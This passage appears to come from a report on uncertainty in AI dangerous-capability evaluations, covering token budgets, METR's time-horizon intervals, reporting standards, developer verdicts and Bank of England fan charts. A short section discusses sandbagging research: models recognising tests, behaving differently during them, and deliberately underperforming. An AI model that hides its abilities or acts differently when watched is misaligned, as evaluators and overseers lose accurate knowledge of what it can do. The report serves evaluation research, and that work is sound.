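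Limits on computing can hide even more capability. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that a model can read and write in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens could have recorded 2,000 failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate. With a larger budget, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

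The token budget also changes a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. In the past, extra budget rarely made much difference because models soon got stuck, but AISI found that this began to change for hacking tasks in November 2025.

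The size of the gap depends heavily on the subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models' scores at typical published budgets with their scores at much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Average gain from a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 11.7 points |
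| TerminalBench | Command-line software tasks | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 points |

The gains in software are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there, up to about 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A failure at the usual budget is therefore better evidence of inability in medical questions than in hacking. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed cap may understate their abilities by more as models improve. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more computing still lets the model solve harder tasks. Even scores that stop rising as the budget grows aren't conclusive, because different tools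 or a different way of spending the tokens might raise them again.

Human participants can also fail to get the best from a model. In the novice trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to quantify. Models can already recognise some tests and behave differently during them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report an exercise in which testers could not reliably tell which models researchers had trained to underperform. Training these models on a single correct example restored their full scores, but models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to may be harder to correct. The exercise involved too few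 models to estimate how often testers would detect underperformance.

Evaluators can look for signs of underperformance in a model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the test conditions gave METR more confidence in the scores. This evidence is useful, but depends on the reasoning being informative and OpenAI's answers being accurate.

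### How often would the tests miss a danger?

Finding no dangerous capability is reassuring only to the extent that the tests were likely to detect one if it existed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. At each level y, the tests have a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect danger at that level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level detected, which is a lower bound because the tests can miss a danger but are assumed never to give a false alarm.

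If the threshold is at y* and the AI system has reached a higher level y_t, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from y* to y_t

This is a continuous version of (1 − p)^n. Each additional test that could have detected the danger multiplies the chance of missing it by a number below one.

In one illustration, severity runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level, the chance of missing a system that has reached 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built the harder tests, the chance rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41%. The chance exceeds 80% if the threshold is well inside the poorly tested range.

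These differences greatly affect how much a clean result should lower an evaluator's estimate that the system has crossed the threshold. Suppose the evaluator puts that chance at 50% before testing. After a clean result, it falls to 8% if the tests miss 8% of crossings, to 29% if they miss 41%, and only to 44% if they miss 80%.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and say the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, and found it hard to infer real sensitivities from them. The formula is therefore unsuitable for calculating the actual chance of missing a danger, but it shows why evaluators need tests beyond the threshold as well as below it.

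Some mistakes would leave the sensitivity to a particular danger at zero, however many tests the evaluator ran. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed the tests:

- The evaluators have considered every way the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task by some other route.
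- The evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities adequately.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for human misuse, if they know the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no person had considered.

Claims about future models rest on seven assumptions. The first two are that evaluators have covered the threats the next models could pose, and that their tests are good measures of "precursor" skills, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ability. The next two are that the dangerous ability requires those skills and that evaluators elicit them adequately. The fifth is that the gap in computing between the precursors and the danger is large enough for someone to notice in time. The last two are that evaluators track everything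 that makes models more capable and forecast accurately from it. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend all these assumptions in public.

### Can a safety margin replace an exact bound?

If a model is far from dangerous, exact bounds on sampling uncertainty are unnecessary. According to AISI, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. It would have made no practical difference whether the upper bound on their success rate at taking over a corporate network was 14% or 17%.

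A score of zero does not show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has the same success rate, zero, as a model that completes none. To measure the difference, evaluators need easier tasks or a record of partial progress. AISI counts steps, and found that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, while the next best model averaged 16. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each of its 15 rejected submissions, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. A model that scored zero could therefore have been a real help to someone able to make those fixes.

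The margin also has to be wider than the elicitation gap and the progress expected before the next test combined. On AISI's hacking tasks, the larger token budget multiplied the time horizon by seven. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about 13 months of progress. If the next test is six months away, progress adds another factor of 2.4, for a total of about 17. A model measured at 2 hours could therefore be followed by one capable of 34-hour tasks before the next test. The developer would need a margin of about 17 times the measured horizon, even before allowing for faster progress or better tools.

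Evaluators can attempt this calculation for hacking because they have measured how scores change with budget and over time. For help with biological weapons, the novice trial gives one comparison, using models from 2025. Its interval is too wide to show how close those models were to a twofold effect. A developer who relies on a safety margin for biological weapons therefore needs evidence from outside the test to justify the margin's size.

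## What happened when METR published very wide intervals?

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an upper bound about 11 times the lower. Few evaluators have shown such a wide interval to so many people. METR's chart of time horizons was already one of the best known in AI, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting screenshots of it.

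### How METR gets from task times to an interval

METR first determines how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (For two times, this is the square root of their product. One very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average.) If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in METR's 228-task suite have an expert's estimate.

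The AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Longer tasks have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

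The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Opus 4.5 it was only 27 minutes, which implies a very gentle slope, with a β of about 0.585. The curve predicts a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and still predicts 30% on tasks of just over 20 hours.

METR calculates the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits a new curve to the resulting sample and records where the curve crosses 50%. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossing points form the interval.

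A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR has kept its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because results vary so much from task to task, more precision has to come from more tasks.

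### Why the upper end was so high

When the curve slopes gently, a small change in success rates moves the 50% crossing point a long way. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of roughly five-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon on the same slope would have been about 9 hours 40 minutes, double the headline number.

METR also had very few long tasks. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the suite it used for this estimate took people eight hours or more. Each random redraw leaves out over a third of the task families on average. If it leaves out long tasks that the model failed, the remaining data do little to pull the curve down, and the crossing point can end up far to the right. Many more short tasks constrained the lower end of the interval.

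METR did not believe its own upper bound. When it announced the result, it said the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. Its staff had used the model and seen its other benchmark scores, and they would have been surprised if further work had shown a horizon of 20 hours or more. METR sensibly stated this evidence separately from the bootstrap interval, which used only the task results, so readers could tell the two apart. Its report would have been more useful if it had also given the range it did believe.

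Adding tasks soon lowered the upper end of the interval. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% to 5 hours 20 minutes. The new interval ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours, and its upper end was more than eight hours lower than before.

This update also gives a rough check on the older intervals. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates fall inside the old intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4, whose estimate dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0. But the two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should agree more often than if all the tasks were new. The new long tasks also had a weakness, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31.

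### When models outgrew the tasks

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that reached 98 hours. In March, METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve too flat and overestimated the horizons of the strongest models. After the correction, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

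The longest task in the suite takes a person less than about 30 hours. The part of the interval above that comes from extending the curve past the data, so both the 98-hour and 66-hour figures depend more on the logistic formula than on how Opus 4.6 performed. By April, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

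METR reported the next record differently. In May, it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR considered 16 hours about the longest horizon that its existing tasks could measure. Only five of those tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR also added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

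Reporting a minimum was better than reporting another precise-looking estimate, but "at least 16 hours" sounds like a floor, and the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. Anyone who wanted a cautious lower limit should have used 8.5 hours. The 16-hour figure marked the point where METR's tasks stopped being informative.

### What the printed interval leaves out

METR published a list of the main sources of uncertainty in March 2026. Only one of them is in the printed interval.

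| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | METR's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in both directions |
| Shape of the success curve | No | For recent models, 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as long |
| Dropping tasks that are public | No | Usually small for 50% horizons, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in human task times | No | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
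| More complex statistical models | No | Unclear |

The choice of curve can have odd effects. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% later. METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

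A handful of tasks can affect the estimate just as much. When METR dropped the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, five machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 scored far higher than Opus 4.5. Leaked answers were a possible cause, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR attributed the drop to the large influence that a few tasks can have on the result.

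METR found that reasonable alternative analyses mostly give estimates inside the printed intervals, but several of them lower the estimate. When METR both corrected for errors in the human times and dropped the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 5 hours 20 minutes with the standard curve, right at the bottom of the printed interval, and slightly below it with two of the other curves. METR warned against relying heavily on these figures because the correction is very uncertain. But if the estimate is probably too high, the whole interval should move down, and widening it at both ends would not fix the problem.

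How long tasks take humans is the hardest part to estimate. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. When the times are noisy, those of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a bias in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Adding the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

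The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An interval that spans a factor of two can cover a trivial or a substantial difference in ability, depending on where it falls on the chart.

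### The critics, and METR's answers

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes a common complaint, that METR's benchmark is too small. One commenter defended the wide intervals as standard practice and pointed out that METR could have printed narrower ones by choosing a confidence level of about 70%. The commenter also asked how hard it would be to design new tasks. The reply was that METR's existing data on how long tasks take humans had required several researcher-years and was still incomplete, and that longer tasks would cost far more.

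In a January 2026 note on misreadings, one of the original paper's main authors conceded much of the criticism. The author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. According to the note, METR had done the least work that would give a robust result because tasks and human timings were so expensive, and the small number of tasks was becoming a problem.

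The note's defence is that the trend matters more than any one model. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one estimate barely changes the slope. The evidence mostly supports this. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%, though changing the tasks had a larger effect. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on METR's enlarged suite and 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

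A reliable slope is useful for forecasting AI progress. At a doubling time of 131 days, the original interval for Opus 4.5 covers about 15 months of progress, which is tolerable in a forecast several years ahead. But a developer who has to decide about one model needs a more precise estimate of that model's capability. If the developer had set a capability threshold at eight hours, they could not have told from the interval whether the model had crossed it.

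The January note also suggested that a more flexible curve would be better, although METR had kept the logistic curve because it was simple and there were too few tasks to support a much more complex one. Nguyen and Fithian later addressed the shortage of tasks by fitting a single flexible curve shape for all the AIs together, and this predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

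Other critics doubt that the horizons apply to real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising extrapolations, and METR had already warned that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In one follow-up, METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer-use tasks. Gaps this large are far outside any interval METR has published, because the bootstrap only resamples tasks of the kind already in the suite.

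### Did readers use the interval?

Many readers saw only the single number. A Hacker News thread on the Opus 4.5 result combined the title of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, with the figure of 4 hours 49 minutes but left out the interval. An early comment described watching an agent work for more than four hours. Another reader explained that the figure measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI runs. METR's January note lists this misreading first.

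Some readers used the interval to make the result sound more dramatic. As part of a case for alarm, the newsletter Natural 20 gave the original 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and said the confidence interval went up to 98 hours, or more than two working weeks, without mentioning the lower end. It also said Opus 4.5 could "reliably complete" tasks of over five hours, although the model's 80% horizon was under half an hour. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood had gone from feverish to panicked after the latest results that February.

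A few readers did take the width of the interval into account. One forum commenter argued that people were reading too much into the Opus 4.5 result, because the interval was so wide and the estimate was out of line with other benchmarks. The commenter used those benchmarks to estimate a horizon of 190 to 210 minutes, well inside METR's interval but in its lower part. When METR later enlarged its task suite, its estimate rose to 320 minutes, further from the commenter's.

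Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the most careful use of an interval. In January 2026, she had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally and looked at the tasks instead. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents elsewhere had built a web browser and a compiler. She raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

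Cotra's reasoning shows that a result with a wide interval can still be informative. The interval was too wide to distinguish 8 hours from 30, but the individual results still made it implausible that agents would be struggling with 24-hour tasks ten months later. Most readers couldn't have made that argument from the chart, which shows one dot and one bar for each model. A line under the chart saying how many long tasks there were and how many the model solved would have helped them more than reporting the interval to another decimal place.

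### New tasks and no single number

METR introduced tasks in November 2026 that take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. AI abilities were still growing exponentially on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, devote a section to robustness checks and an appendix to diagnostics for the time horizons. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

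Adding longer tasks should lower the upper ends of the intervals, as it did for Opus 4.5, but precise horizon estimates are unlikely. Even before models began to outgrow the old suite, METR's intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of two is a little over four months of growth in the longest horizon.

METR also tested models on work without an answer key. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and to score philosophical arguments. METR staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models had still improved on this work, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

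Newsroom America's summary reports the exponential trend without giving an interval for any model. It also gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months, though METR's figure was about seven. But it does report that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, which is more useful than the width of an error bar to anyone wondering whether AI can take over research. Verbal grades are also uncertain, and an evaluator can show some of that uncertainty by reporting how often independent graders agreed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

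## How much uncertainty do developers and evaluators report?

METR shows an uncertainty interval for every model on its chart. Developers publish their own results in model reports, also called system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how they tested it. Even the most detailed reports from 2025 differed in what they included, and one might give an error bar for a test when another gave none for a version of the same test.

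### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the AI governance research centre GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A report can meet each of the standard's 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can meet all of them.

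STREAM gives a report partial credit for uncertainty if it includes a measure such as a 95% confidence interval or a standard error. Full credit also requires the number of runs and, if people took the test for comparison, an interval for their scores. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% (interval 42.1% to 52.5%) and 15 experts average 62% (interval 51.7% to 72.3%). Most of the uncertainty about the gap between the two averages comes from the small number of experts.

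STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure of uncertainty and doesn't make them explain what it covers. The invented model took the whole test ten times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. The standard error is therefore 8.2/√10 = 2.6 points, and two standard errors are 5.2 points, which is the distance from 47.3% to either end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs, not the choice of questions. A later version of the standard should have evaluators state which kind of uncertainty the interval includes.

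Several other criteria cover uncertainty that an interval leaves out. A report should give results under different testing conditions, or state that the developer tried no others. In the invented example, better scaffolding, a larger budget and taking the best of five answers raise the score from 47.3% to 63.7%, a gain about three times the distance from the original score to the edge of its interval. A report should also predict how much performance might improve over the next three to six months, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. In the sample text, three of eight safety staff object to a risk rating, each for a different reason.

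Readers also need a threshold to compare an interval with. STREAM asks developers which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. It also asks what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, which it calls a falsification condition, and whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. An interval from 42% to 52% is reassuring if the developer had said that any score below 60% rules the ability out. If the threshold was 50%, the same interval is inconclusive because it includes scores on both sides.

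### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, all three settled the disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

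All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic and OpenAI gave human baselines without confidence intervals. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. Readers need both intervals and a human baseline to judge whether a model beats experts by more than chance. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini outperformed experts on three of its six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. This comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

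The o3 report shows how an error bar can miss the main problem with a result. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier, single-answer version may no longer distinguish between strong models. An error bar around 59% would have reflected the limited number of questions, but not this possible flaw in the test.

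None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what result would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic described one private test of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. On a test that short, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points either way.

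At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reporting on individual tests met far fewer. Google's best-reported test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve their reporting considerably just by copying one another's practices. The researchers chose these reports for their detail, and some other companies published too little to grade.

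### Verdicts in 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from the kind of test-score thresholds that STREAM favours. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts less emphasis on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on overall risk assessments. According to the summary, the model had reached the top of the scale on many tests, so Anthropic relied on judgement.

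In a July system card, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 largely by comparing it with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, does the same for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model trained for biology, in one of its own framework's categories.

| Model | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Has "likely crossed" the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons | Can provide specific, actionable information |
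| Claude Opus 5 | Below the threshold for automated AI research | Comparable to Mythos 5, and not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Treated as above the threshold for known weapons but below the one for novel weapons | Differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its weaknesses |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | High but not Critical in biology and chemistry | Test results met the High threshold and fell below the Critical one |

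These verdicts put each model in a category without giving a probability that the category is right. The word "likely" in the Mythos Preview verdict is the only sign of doubt, and it could mean 60% or 95%.

Some of the reasons would be more informative with a range. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. That statement would be consistent with an estimate of 1.2 times and a range of 1.1 to 1.3, but also with an estimate of 1.9 times and a range of 1.4 to 2.6, which would be much more worrying. In the same summary, Anthropic describes a small drop in election integrity scores as "within the margin of error", so it does use sampling uncertainty to interpret some results. For biology, it reports only that the difference from Mythos 5.1 was modest.

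A small difference from the last model is also weak reassurance if a developer relies on it repeatedly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the models used for comparison can keep getting more capable, which obscures how capable the new one is in absolute terms. Noisy tests make this worse. With the 107 text-only virology questions, evaluators can reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between two models. Three releases in a row could each improve by 6 points without a clear change at any step, and the last would be 18 points above the model that the developer originally judged safe.

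Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5.5 on the size of the change and also on specific weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from the higher category. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1 from outside, reports that Anthropic was assessing whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers, using both automated tests and tests run by people. The newest automated test that MCNAIR knew of for this threshold was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. Because Anthropic named the weaknesses, outsiders can check whether the next model still has them. This is close to a falsification condition, though Anthropic would have to say which improvements would change the verdict.

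Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Reports have to state which configuration a score describes, because a low score for Fable might reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability, and an uncertainty range around the score would not show which.

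A verbal scale can also mix up the level of a risk with uncertainty about it. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty. A reader who saw only the label could not tell whether Anthropic had become less certain or had confidently found that the risk had grown.

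When evaluators report the number of successes and attempts, rather than only a percentage, readers can calculate uncertainty intervals themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower and 6 of 10 at The Last Ones. The 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, respectively. Ten attempts at each attack are too few to show which is harder for the model.

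### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims broader than the test supports, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026). NIST described the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, and invited comments until 31 March. International guidance published in July still linked to the draft.

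*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. This matches the Wilson interval; the usual normal approximation would give 76% to 90%. ISED also explains that the interval reflects how the score might have differed if the model had faced other, similar questions, a point STREAM leaves open.

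ISED's advice on comparing models is less precise. It warns that scores of 83 and 87 may have overlapping intervals, in which case there might be no statistical reason to prefer either model. This is sensible for a four-point gap, but overlap is a poor general test of whether two models differ when both answered the same questions, as the paired comparison of models scoring 50% and 60% showed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to consider statistical power when choosing a test, to use statistically robust human baselines, and to check automated grading against human judgement. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves uplift studies and most problems specific to agent tests to other guidance. Uplift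 studies and agent tests are often the closest to real harm, and their small samples make uncertainty especially important.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the same document, which cites an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security. This takes more than an error bar, because evaluators must show that the test supports its conclusion under the test conditions, that the results carry over to real use, and that others can reproduce them.

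### Reasons for reporting less

Cost is the most practical objection to reporting intervals. Repeated runs use computing and staff time, especially on agent tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators must balance statistical power against their budgets, and treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of tests are good practice. But an evaluator can calculate an interval from one run of the questions with a formula, so high costs can justify a wide interval but not leaving it out. In Miller's example of a 100-question test, ten runs narrow the interval from 9.8 points either way to 6.2. A developer may reasonably decide that the narrower interval isn't worth the money, as long as it reports the wider one.

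Writing everything up also takes time, and developers often have tight release schedules. McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep the burden low by asking for information a careful evaluator should already have. They found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and they supply a three-page template. They also suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. STREAM asks how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which would help readers judge how carefully the team had interpreted them.

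The security objection is stronger for some details than for others. Test questions about weapons could help an attacker, and so could the methods that got a model past its safeguards. ISED recommends withholding these from the public while sharing them, where appropriate, with governments, trusted evaluators or the developer. It also recommends holding back part of every test set so that developers cannot train on it. The public should still learn how evaluators built and checked the test. Intervals and the numbers of questions and runs would help an attacker very little, so security is a poor reason to leave them out.

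Commercial secrecy mostly concerns elicitation, since the prompts, tools and training that get the best performance from a model may be valuable to competitors. STREAM does not require developers to publish proprietary methods. A developer can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust that body's judgement of the elicitation, which can move a score by more than the width of its error bar. The statement would be more useful if it included the body's own estimate of how much higher the score might go.

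## How is a fan chart built, and how accurate have its ranges been?

Unlike AI evaluators' ranges, the Bank of England's fan charts have a long record of outcomes to check them against. The Bank published the first chart in February 1996, according to *The Inflation Report projections*, a February 1998 article by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, three of its economists. Some accounts instead give 1992, 1993 or 1998. The UK adopted an inflation target in 1992, and in February 1993 the Bank began publishing a two-year inflation forecast with a single plain band around it. The article's own publication date may explain the 1998 date.

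The plain band was centred on the central forecast, the single path a forecaster presents as most likely. It extended on either side by the average size of the Bank's past errors, so inflation should have landed inside the band just over half the time. Readers often mistook the edges for upper and lower limits on inflation. They also paid too much attention to small changes in the central forecast, and the Bank replaced the band with a chart of the whole distribution.

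### Choosing the centre, the width and the skew

Since 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, has decided the shape of the fan. It starts with the central forecast, which is the mode, or single most likely value, of the distribution. Staff calculate this forecast from the committee's main assumptions about the economy.

To set the fan's width, staff start with the errors in the Bank of England's forecasts over the previous ten years. The Monetary Policy Committee then widens or narrows the fan if it thinks the future is more or less uncertain than the past. In February 2003, it temporarily widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq (Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2005, *Assessing the MPC’s fan charts*, Bank of England).

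The committee also chooses a skew, which makes the fan wider on the side where it sees more risk. In 1997, for example, several building societies (lenders owned by their customers) became banks and gave their members windfalls. The Bank thought members would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year. If that was wrong, they were much more likely to spend more than less.

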